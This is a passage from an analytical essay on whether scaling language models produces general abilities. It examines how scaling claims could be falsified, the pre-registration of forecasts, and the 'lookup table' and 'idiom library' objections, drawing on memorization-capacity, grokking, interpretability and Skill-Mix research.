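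Believers have changed their terms as well. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a response to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which was historically central to the idea of AGI. The meaning of "scaling" has changed too. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, Marcus recalls that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed away from scaling pretraining alone and suggested that new scaling laws might hold for inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Such laws may well exist, but success from longer reasoning would not confirm a prediction that larger pretraining runs would be enough.

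Many claims are so vague that the people who make them never need to revise them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He specifies no task or date, and because he says "just", almost no result could prove him wrong, since every leading laboratory also changes its methods. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, finds vague claims on both sides, where people could have made claims that can be proved wrong. Some say that AI can never reason, when they could say that it will never beat a human at Go. Others say that AI will be as smart as people with PhDs, when they could say that it will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley.

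### Is the strong hypothesis falsifiable?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the problem is the strong scaling hypothesis itself. They accept that the weak version is falsifiable but call it uninteresting, because people care about loss only for its supposed link to ability.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin begin their objection to the strong hypothesis by defining "emergent". They adopt two criteria from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, that an emergent ability appears sharply and that nobody can easily predict when. If unpredictability is part of the hypothesis, it implies only that larger models may have new abilities. A model that lacks an ability is not a counterexample, because the next one may have it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". They contrast it with psychology, where some researchers also describe mental abilities as emergent. Those researchers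 start from abilities that people plainly have and propose mechanisms for them, which experiments can refute.

A second argument concerns measurement. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which gives psychologists some reason to think that the tests measure a common ability. Commentators had reported IQ scores of 150 for GPT-4 and 100 for Claude 3, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider these scores effectively meaningless, because the models' results did not show the correlations needed to interpret them the same way. They add that researchers know roughly what reading other minds does for apes, which is to help them cooperate and compete with one another. Researchers have no comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for, so it is hard for them to know which tests to give it.

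The first argument works against the hypothesis as believers often state it, but they don't have to make unpredictability part of it. They can name abilities and dates, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend, and such predictions can clearly fail. The AI Futures Project did this in its scenario AI 2027, and its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

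A missed deadline refutes only the predicted date, however. A believer can set a later date and keep the hypothesis, because the hypothesis doesn't specify one. Strict falsification can't resolve this, but comparing the probabilities each side assigned can help. Suppose a believer gives 70 percent to each of three successive deadlines, even after the earlier ones have passed without success, and a skeptic gives 5 percent each time. Together, the three failures favor the skeptic by about 32 to 1. The believer may still hold the hypothesis after that, but everyone can see how strongly the record favors the skeptic's forecasts.

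Another problem is that a prediction that gives only a date tests how fast AI is improving, whatever the cause. If a model passes on time because of a better algorithm, people who credit algorithms may have expected this as confidently as believers in scaling did. A test of the strong hypothesis therefore has to tie the ability to loss or compute, for instance by predicting that models trained by the same method will gain it once their loss falls below a stated value.

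The measurement argument is harder to answer. Registration can establish that a model passed a test, but not that the test measures general intelligence. The two sides would have to agree beforehand that it does, or at least each state how likely a model without general intelligence would be to pass.

### What a registration has to fix

A usable registration settles seven things. The example in the last column is invented, but a stranger could score it.

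| To be fixed | Loose version | Version that can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Scale brings reasoning | More pretraining compute, with the method unchanged, lets a model solve unfamiliar kinds of puzzle |
| Task | Hard puzzles | 50 puzzles of a described type, which a named panel writes after the model's release |
| Threshold | Does well | At least 40 correct first answers |
| Eligible models | The best AI | The first public model with at least 100 times the pretraining compute of a named earlier one |
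| Elicitation | Suitable prompting | The panel's text, one hour per puzzle, a code interpreter, no web access and no human help |
| Judge | Anyone can see it | The panel, with a named arbitrator for disputes |
| Date | Soon | December 31, 2029 |

Each side also has to state its probability, because otherwise they haven't agreed how much the result should count. Carlini's questionnaire collects such commitments by having readers give the probability of an event for about half of its roughly 30 questions and, for the rest, a range they are 90 percent sure will contain the answer. Carlini promised yearly reminders until 2030, and Carlini (2025) could report only the distribution of answers so far. The survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* likewise recorded people's forecasts a year ahead.

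Even a carefully worded prediction can be hard to judge. Planned Obsolescence's newsletter post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks ten predictions from January 2026 about what AI would do that year. The one about playing Pokémon handled elicitation well, ruling out special training and any supporting software that gave more help than a named public project. But it asked for play as good as a typical ten-year-old's, and the author later had to consider whether to compare hours of play or the computation used by the model and the child's brain.

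It was even harder to judge a prediction about whether AI would write, from scratch, a mathematics paper that a top journal or conference could publish. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but readers told the author that the systems could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. The author had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, and judged the prediction ambiguous as worded but "beaten in spirit". A skeptic could reasonably reject that judgment. By contrast, nobody needed to interpret the prediction about the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, because the organizers had fixed the problems and the marking scheme, and several systems got full marks.

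Requiring precise predictions introduces its own bias. Planned Obsolescence admits to choosing its tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. A skeptic whose real doubt is about messy work with no clear measure of success may have trouble pre-registering that doubt at all.

Appointing experts to judge whether a company has reached AGI doesn't help much if they have no test to apply. Under the contract that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Scientific American asks how the panel would decide.

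### How a good registration can still fail

Publishing a test invites developers to train for it. Suppose this raises the believer's probability of a pass from 70 to 90 percent and the skeptic's from 5 to 50. A pass would then shift the odds toward the believer by a factor of 1.8 instead of 14. Writing the questions after the model's release helps, but developers can still train on thousands of similar ones. The skeptic's 5 percent may have been an honest estimate for a model that had not been trained on similar questions, so the registration should state how much of this training is allowed.

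Developers also keep some of their strongest models private. If the registration covers only public models, a failure by the deadline doesn't show that no model could have passed. If it also covers private models, a developer can announce a pass and not report failures, which brings back the selection problem in the first table. A rule based on compute also requires developers' cooperation, since outsiders can only estimate how much compute a training run used.

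Forecasters could also select their evidence by privately registering many predictions and later showing only the one that came true. Sites for registering studies have partial defenses against this. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and OSF makes registrations public after a delay.

### Registering a test for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes using a model's release date as a safeguard in studies that use language models as instruments, for example to label documents. In these studies, a researcher can p-hack by changing the prompt or settings until the labels give a statistically significant result. Ordinary pre-registration can't prevent this, because the researcher can try different prompts and settings on an existing model before registering. Under the protocol, researchers refine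 their procedure on current models, register it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released.

The team tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, all presumably by humans. In the other, models judged which of two days had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries, and the later day was lower in about half the pairs. The team ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four developers. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it pushed the result at least three percentage points above the true value.

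On the peer reviews, 17 of 23 hacks failed to carry over to the next model, and on the diaries, 32 of 44 failed. The team also followed its own protocol, registering on March 25, 2026, then testing Grok 4.20, the first eligible release. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed. Even when the researchers simulated a cheat who chose the most promising combination, the protocol stopped at least 60 percent of hacks. Someone registering on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model.

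Chance probably explains much of the diary result. A labeler that flipped a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach the 53 percent threshold about 31 percent of the time, and Thomas and colleagues note that conventional significance would require 59 percent. In their published results, about 24 percent of all valid diary runs crossed the threshold, and 27 percent of hacks carried over, so a hack on one model barely raised the chance of a hack on the next. The protocol is still useful because it removes the advantage of searching and leaves only the ordinary rate of false alarms. But it doesn't make the models themselves reliable, since at least one combination still produced a hack on four of the six models released after the registration.

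Much of this would carry over to tests of ability. Neither believers nor skeptics can search an unreleased model for results that favor their side. The proposed template also requires forecasters to specify details they often forget, such as how to treat unreadable answers and whether a model from a new family qualifies. A ten-day wait also helps guard against training for the test, since a model that close to release has probably finished most of its training.

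But the protocol mainly guards against false positives, and a test of ability can also produce false negatives. Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced no usable results under any of the 11 combinations on either task, so the team excluded it. A strict capability test might have recorded this as a failure, although a model of that kind can surely choose between two labels. Prompts that suit today's models may work poorly with the next one. A fair registration would therefore give a named team a fixed amount of time to adapt the prompts on practice questions before the real test.

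The next model will also probably be only slightly better than the last. If the believer gives it a 12 percent chance of passing and the skeptic gives it 10, a pass multiplies the odds in the believer's favor by only 1.2. To separate the two views, the registered prediction would have to be about a much larger model, which could take years to build and give developers plenty of time to train for the test.

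## The lookup-table objection

Even when a model passes a carefully registered test, a skeptic can ask how it found the answers. The lookup-table objection, taken literally, is that the model stored question-and-answer pairs during training and retrieves the pair that matches the test question. A high score would then show only how much the model has stored, and a larger model would just store more pairs.

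Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, collects examples of this view, such as the claim by Dentella and colleagues that models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns". Test scores alone can't settle whether a model looks up its answers or works them out because, as Yetman points out, a table can reproduce any finite set of answers. But researchers can count the entries such a table would need, and they can look inside the network.

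### Block's machine

The classic example of a lookup table that seems intelligent comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* imagines a judge exchanging typed sentences with a machine for an hour. A large team has already written down every conversation that fits into an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

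The machine would pass any test of that length, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behavior determines this, rather than its inner workings.

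Someone can agree with Block that such a table would not be intelligent and still deny that language models are tables. Block considered the objection that the table would be impossibly large. George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences. If 10^15 of these make sense, a figure Block admits is arbitrary, and about 100 of them fit in an hour, there are 10^1500 possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his argument only needed the machine to be logically possible. That is a good reply in an argument about the concept of intelligence, but it does not help anyone who claims that an existing model works this way.

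Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a lookup-table machine could physically sustain a conversation. Shieber assumed that speech carries about 17 bits per second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A machine that stored one bit in every Planck volume, roughly the smallest volume with physical meaning, could last about 27 seconds before its signals took too long to reach the right entry. A machine with a one-mile radius that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimeter would last under six seconds.

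A complete table of ordinary conversation therefore can't exist. A skeptic could still argue that models store partial tables and fail on questions the tables don't cover. Arithmetic is a good test of this because the number of possible questions is known.

### How large a table fits in a model

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a network can store by training small GPT-style models on random token sequences. Such data contain no rule to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. With more data, the amount each model stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. At 3.6 bits each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could hold about 79 gigabytes.

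There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, which make 8.1 billion ordered pairs. Their sums take 179,999 different values, so each answer needs about 17.5 bits and the whole lookup table about 18 gigabytes. The table below repeats the calculation for other lengths. The calculation assumes that an entry's position identifies the question, so only the answers take up space. The last column gives GPT-3's accuracy after seeing some solved examples, as listed in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022). OpenAI also tested shorter numbers, but none longer than five digits.

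| Digits in each number | Ordered pairs | Size of the table | Compared with GPT-3's capacity | GPT-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 | 7.6 kilobytes | almost nothing | 100% |
| 3 | 810,000 | 1.1 megabytes | 0.001% | 80% |
| 4 | 81 million | 143 megabytes | 0.2% | 26% |
| 5 | 8.1 billion | 18 gigabytes | 22% | 9% |
| 6 | 810 billion | 2.1 terabytes | 27 times | |
| 10 | 8.1 × 10^19 | 345 million terabytes | 4.4 billion times | |

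The capacity figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the published capacity measurements had under 7 million parameters, and GPT-3 is about 25,000 times larger. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured 0.785 bits in very small networks. At 0.785 bits, the five-digit table would not quite fit in GPT-3. But each extra digit makes the table more than a hundred times larger, so even the lowest of these estimates lowers the limit by only one digit. No model near GPT-3's size could answer arbitrary ten-digit sums from a table.

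Lack of capacity can't explain GPT-3's errors on shorter sums. A complete table of four-digit sums would use 0.2 percent of its capacity, yet GPT-3 got about three quarters of such sums wrong. If GPT-3 retrieved its answers, the most likely reason for the errors is that most of the table's entries never appeared in its training data.

### Most of the answers were never in the training data

To check this, OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training data for the three-digit problems in their arithmetic test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that they found 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. A model that could answer only the problems it had read would have scored about 1 percent on the additions and less on the subtractions, but GPT-3 scored 80 percent on the additions and 94 percent on the subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing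 each problem, so it would have missed numbers written in a column or in reverse order. But for retrieval to explain the addition score, the search would have to have missed nearly a hundred additions for every one it found.

Even GPT-3's poor score on five-digit sums, 9.3 percent, is hard to explain by retrieval. OpenAI drew both numbers uniformly at random from 0 to 99,999, which gives 10 billion possible questions. A table that answered 9.3 percent of them would need about 930 million entries. GPT-3 had room for that many, but its training text is unlikely to have contained so many different five-digit sums.

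A more recent search, reported in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), had similar results. It looked for 98 test sums of each length in the public data used for the later stages of one model family's training, and found 76 of the two-digit sums, one four-digit sum (9999 + 1 = 10000), and none of the six-digit sums. This is weaker evidence because the search left out the much larger pretraining data. But no training set could include most of the possible sums once the numbers are long enough. Morris and colleagues mention a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token had been a complete sum of two ten-digit numbers, the data would have covered fewer than one in five million of the possible pairs.

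### When memorizing stops paying

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern explains why a network might start with a lookup table and later stop using it. Gwern pictures a large network as containing many sub-models that compete to predict the data. Those that memorize are the easiest to represent and the quickest to learn. A network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would take. But the internet contains far more arithmetic than that, and a sub-model that memorized all of it would be so large that training would penalize it. Eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums correctly "just is arithmetic".

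Gwern had no experiment to support this in 2020. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, later observed such a switch in a very small network. They trained it on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

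Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the network's parameters how it was adding:

1. It turns each number into an angle and represents it by a sine and a cosine. The angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines them with identities from trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
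4. It adds up the results for five values of k. A wrong answer may come close to 1 for one value, but not for all five.

When the researchers removed those five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, but removing the other 95 percent slightly improved it. They also found that the general method had begun to form well before the jump in accuracy, which came only as training removed the memorized answers.

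The network had ample room to store the answers to its training sums. Those answers amount to about 26,000 bits, and a network with its dimensions has roughly 225,000 parameters, enough to store them about 30 times over at 3.6 bits per parameter. The switch seems to have depended on weight decay, a common rule that penalizes large parameters during training, since it did not happen without some penalty of this kind.

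Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this into a testable theory. A mechanism that memorizes must change with nearly every new example, so the parameters it needs grow with the dataset, while a general mechanism can stay as it is. Above some critical dataset size, the general mechanism should therefore be more efficient. The theory predicted two effects that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported. A network that had learned the general method should return to memorizing if it trained further on a small enough dataset, and a network trained near the critical size might generalize only partially. Experiments showed both effects, with one network settling at 83 percent accuracy on unseen examples. These results are much better evidence than an explanation fitted to a known result, though they concern tiny networks.

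Memorizing doesn't always come first, however. Some of Song and Ye's networks had room to memorize but went straight to the general method, because memorizing was slower for them. By their fitted formula, filling a tenth of a network's capacity with random answers takes about 37 passes through the data, and filling half takes about 3,100. Larger networks memorized the same data faster, and they were the ones that memorized first and generalized later. This is a problem for believers who credit size alone, because a larger model can memorize the same data more easily. The pressure toward a general method has to come from having more to learn.

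### Inside game-playing and language models

Li and colleagues trained a network on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts listed only moves, such as A4 or E6, without the rules or a picture of the board. By Yetman's account, up to 99.99 percent of the moves the network proposed were legal. The researchers then retrained it without a quarter of the game tree (the branching set of possible games) and tested it on ordinary games, where 99.98 percent of its moves were legal. A table of move sequences would have had no entry for many of those positions. Li and colleagues also found a record of the board inside the network, and when they altered it mid-game, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

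The Othello network learned only a game with fixed rules, so the result shows what next-token training can produce but doesn't show how a language model does arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied this question in four language models. They ran a model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with its output for a different arithmetic prompt, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce correct answers.

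Most of these neurons followed a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded to a result's remainder after division or to the size of one of the numbers in the problem. If some neurons raise the probability of results from 150 to 180 and others do the same for results ending in 8, both groups make only 158, 168 and 178 more likely, and a few more such rules can single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized sums.

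The study is stronger evidence against a literal table because it covered only numbers up to about 1,000, a range for which a table would have been easy to store. About 500,000 additions have a total in that range, and at 3.6 bits per parameter, their answers would take the capacity of about 1.4 million parameters, less than 0.02 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model. But the result doesn't support the strongest version of Gwern's argument, because the models' method was less tidy than that of the network that added by trigonometry.

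In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of its models does addition. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarizes their result as showing that the model handled rough size and fine detail along separate paths. For 36 + 59, a rough path can place the total in the low nineties, while a precise one uses the stored fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they give 95. The table of last digits has only 100 entries, and it works for numbers of any length if the rest of the procedure does. Children also memorize the sums of single digits before they learn to add long numbers, so a model's use of a small table is hardly evidence that it lacks a procedure.

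Naganna and colleagues gave three models the same calculation as symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. A table indexed by wording would need a separate entry for each format, but the models relied partly on the same neurons for all three. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. However, the copied activity may simply have carried over the answer, which is already readable inside the successful run by that stage of processing. The shared neurons are still good evidence that the models reduce different wordings to a common form. *Assign and Add* (2026) found the same kind of sharing in a small model, which used one circuit to add numbers whether they appeared directly or as the values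 of variables.

### What models do look up

The skeptics are right that models store a good deal. Researchers have gotten them to reproduce passages of training text word for word, and Kiyomaru and colleagues, whom Yetman cites, found that this is more common in larger models and for text that appears often in the training data. Morris and colleagues warn that producing a string doesn't prove that a model memorized it, since it might calculate the value of 2^100, for example. A model's capacity also limits how much text it can store verbatim. An 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has about one bit of storage for every 520 tokens.

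Many facts, such as a person's birthplace, can't be worked out from a rule, so a model has to store them. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Lu and colleagues found that the number of facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its size. They estimated that memorizing everything in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. So when a larger model does better on an exam that mostly tests recall, the lookup-table objection may be a fair description of the improvement.

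Arithmetic provides some evidence for the skeptics too. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports Razeghi and colleagues' finding that models are more accurate at arithmetic and at converting units of time when the inputs occur more often in text. Retrieval would produce that pattern, but so would a learned general procedure that handles common numbers better than rare ones.

*Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) gives an example that is harder to dismiss. GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 when asked to add 12345678 and 87654321, but gave the same answer for 12345678 plus 8765432, which is 21111110. The researchers guessed that GPT-3 was remembering the first sum because it appears often online, and they were probably right. They also guessed that GPT-3 could not calculate at all, which is hard to reconcile with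 its 80 percent accuracy on three-digit sums, since a search of its training data found few of those sums.

Some skeptics have replaced the exact table with approximate retrieval, in which a new input gets the answer stored for similar ones. Yetman's example is a translator that has no entry for "kitty" but answers *chaton* because the word shares letter pairs with "kitten". Block suggested shrinking the conversation machine in a similar way, by combining a few stored conversations with a "bag of tricks", and thought this need not make it any smarter. Yetman replies that a system which compares inputs by learned features is already representing those features, so approximate retrieval is no longer an alternative to the view that models process information. The skeptic also loses Block's best reason for calling the machine unintelligent, which was that someone else had already thought of every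 reply.

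## The idiom-library objection

A skeptic who concedes that a model is not a lookup table can still make a stronger objection, that the model is an idiom library. On this view, the model stores many reusable pieces, such as phrases, proof steps, code patterns and templates for standard problems. It answers a new question by selecting and combining these pieces, but it can't create new ones.

Counting doesn't refute this version, because a library's size depends on how many moves it holds, not on how many results they can produce. GPT-3 had no room for a table of ten-digit sums, but it could easily have held the 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. A million moves of 10,000 bits each would fill less than 2 percent of GPT-3's estimated capacity, yet they could form 10^60 different sequences of ten. Showing that a test question never appeared in the training data doesn't refute the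 objection either, since this skeptic already accepts that models can answer new questions.

### Stored programs and approximate retrieval

Chollet (2023), in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, compares a language model to a database of "vector programs". He starts from word2vec, a 2013 system that gave each word a position in a mathematical space. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" led to "queen", although nobody had trained the system to do this. Chollet thinks language models contain millions of similar but far more complex functions. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" select a program, and Shakespeare and the poem are its inputs. Because the space is continuous, a model can also land between two stored programs, which lets it generalize a little but causes errors.

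A forum post, *francois chollet on the limitations of llms in reasoning*, quotes a sharper statement from Chollet. A student who has memorized how to solve ax + b = c can solve 3x + 5 = 2 without having seen it before. Chollet still considers this memorization, "applied to templates rather than pointwise answers". He thinks the more valuable kind of reasoning is working out the method while knowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which he says language models can't do on their own. One commenter asks why the two kinds differ in principle, and why the weaker student couldn't be GPT-4 and the stronger one GPT-6.

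The example supports the reply. Solving ax + b = c means subtracting b and then dividing by a, which combines two operations the student already knows. Chollet describes the missing ability as building new programs "from existing parts". If that description is right, a model that combined parts well enough would have the ability, and the dispute is about how well models combine them.

Chollet's answer has changed. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he discussed the success of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on the ARC puzzles he had designed. He wrote that models had long been unable to recombine stored functions into a new program, and added, "The o series of models fixes that." He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, each serving as a program written in ordinary language. But in March 2026, in Fast Company's *A top AI researcher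 explains the limitations of current models*, he said models have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time". The two statements are compatible only if "fixes" meant that o3 had some of this ability and "very low" describes how much current models have. In that case, a claim that models lack an ability has become a claim that they have too little of it, and assessing that claim requires a standard for how much is enough.

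The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what models do as "universal approximate retrieval", in which a model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word and so mixes pieces of its training text. His *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) divides planning into knowing what each action requires and changes, and assembling actions into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. He thinks models are good at supplying the knowledge, and that people mistake this for planning when nobody tries to carry out the plan.

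Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a standard set of problems about stacking blocks, and it solved about 30 percent. When the researchers gave the objects and actions misleading or meaningless names, its performance plummeted, although ordinary planning programs had no trouble. This is a good test because renaming keeps the logic of the problem but removes the cues that retrieval would use, though people would probably find the renamed problems harder too. Kambhampati applies a worse standard to further training on planning problems. He says success after such training would only show that developers had converted planning into retrieval, so no amount of it could count against his view.

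In the comments on *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Skalse similarly suggested that a model might write like a person by using "a truly massive ensemble of simple heuristics", without reproducing the logic behind the text. Skalse asked readers to imagine an enormous random forest (a model that pools the votes of many simple decision trees) trained on GPT-3's data. Skalse thought it would probably write impressively, but doubted that many people would expect a bigger one to lead to general AI.

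A commenter replied that this was fairly plausible, but that Skalse had given no reason why such an ensemble couldn't be intelligent. Even for scrambled text such as "= 32 44 +", the best guesses at the missing number are 76, 12 and −12, and a model needs to add and subtract to find them. Skalse then granted that heuristics might amount to intelligence in a loose sense, but doubted that they would carry over to situations unlike the training data. This is the better form of the objection because it concerns what the heuristics can do rather than what to call them. Simple parts can still combine to produce a result that isn't simple, as with the crude neurons that together produce correct sums.

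In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan distinguishes patterns from the "generators" that produce them, and compares models to the ancient astronomers who kept adding circles to their account of the planets without finding the law of gravity. Krishnan trained small networks on elementary cellular automata, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbors'. Such a rule has only eight entries, but Krishnan takes the results as a sign that networks learn patterns more readily than rules. Krishnan also cites a study in which models predicted orbits by approximation, and fairly notes in a footnote that it showed only that ordinary training hadn't produced the law, not that a network couldn't represent it.

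Krishnan thinks reasoning models have the same problem, because the patterns of reasoning they learn also come from data. But Krishnan concedes that models sometimes find generators if their data are varied enough. The network that learned to add by trigonometry is a clear case. Once a skeptic grants this, the question is how often models find generators and under what conditions.

### Counting combinations

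If a model only repeated combinations it had read, it would fail on most new ones. There are about 8.25 × 10^12 ways to choose five skills from 1,000, and pairing each set with each of 100 topics gives 8.25 × 10^14 possible tasks. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) estimates that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, has at most 5 × 10^10 sentences. Even if every sentence began a passage that completed a different task, the collection would cover only one task in 16,500.

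In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal argued that models should nevertheless get better at unseen combinations as they grow. Their theory treats each short text as requiring a random handful of skills from a fixed list, and treats the part of the loss above the floor as a measure of misunderstanding. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten roughly halves that part. The consequence for combinations is easiest to see with pairs of texts:

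1. A model misunderstands some share e of texts that need k skills each.
2. It then misunderstands at most 2e of pairs of texts, and a pair needs 2k skills.
3. Once scaling has halved e, the model handles 2k skills about as reliably as it used to handle k.

Each halving takes a hundred times the compute, so by this reasoning going from five skills to 40 would take a million times the compute. The theory also takes the list of skills as given, so it explains how a model could get better at using a library but not how it could add to one.

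Yu and colleagues tested the prediction with 101 skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; so Q"), and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and dueling. Each skill had an entry or listing on Wikipedia, so it would have appeared in a model's training data. They drew k skills and a topic at random and asked the model for a sensible text of at most k − 1 sentences that used them all. A text earned full marks only if it met every requirement. GPT-4 did the main grading, with human spot checks, and the best of three attempts counted. The strictest scoring left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name.

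| Skills to combine | Possible sets from 101 skills | GPT-4 | GPT-4, harshest scoring | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,050 | 94% | 95% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 166,650 | 68% | 66% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 4.1 million | 52% | 48% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 79 million | 36% | 12% | 4% | |
| 6 | 1.27 billion | 29% | 8% | | |

With only 101 skills, the number of sets isn't large enough to settle the matter, so Yu and colleagues also estimated how rare the skills are. The less common ones each appear in at most 1.44 percent of sentences on average, and the topics in 0.22 percent. If skills occur independently, the expected number of examples of a given five-skill task in the collection is at most

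0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 5 × 10^10 ≈ 0.07

At most about 7 percent of the tasks therefore have an example there, but GPT-4 completed 12 percent of them, so at least two fifths of its successes were new combinations. With six skills, at most about 0.1 percent of the tasks have an example there and GPT-4 completed 8 percent, so nearly all of its successes must have been new.

The five-skill result is fragile. If sets of five skills occur together just 1.8 times as often as chance implies, the gap disappears, and the researchers could check only pairs of skills for independence. GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not released, may also have been much larger than RedPajama. Only about 39 of 100 random five-skill sets would avoid all the common skills, so the 12 percent figure represents about five texts. The six-skill result is based on two or three texts, but it would still hold unless the estimate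 of existing examples were about 80 times too low.

Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 goes beyond a "stochastic parrot", a well-known phrase for a model that merely imitates its training text. The conclusion is reasonable if a parrot is a model that can only repeat whole combinations of skills. It does not answer the idiom-library objection, because GPT-4 combined skills it had already learned, which the skeptic expects it to be able to do.

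### Teaching models to join more skills

Combining skills is partly learnable in its own right. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) further trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 short texts written by GPT-4, none of which used more than three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. When the model had to combine three skills of other kinds, such as logic and inferring what other people think, its success rate rose from 4 percent to 37 percent. Its training had included those skills one at a time, but a version trained only on single-skill texts scored just 5 percent. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model learned a "meta-skill" of combination.

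This ability rarely extended to five skills. The trained model could use a single test skill 96 percent of the time. If combining skills added no difficulty, it would have succeeded with five about 82 percent of the time (0.96^5), but it succeeded 2 percent of the time. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) suggests that this is partly because a model that learns from examples in its prompt has to recognize that a task combines several skills and then match each skill to the right step.

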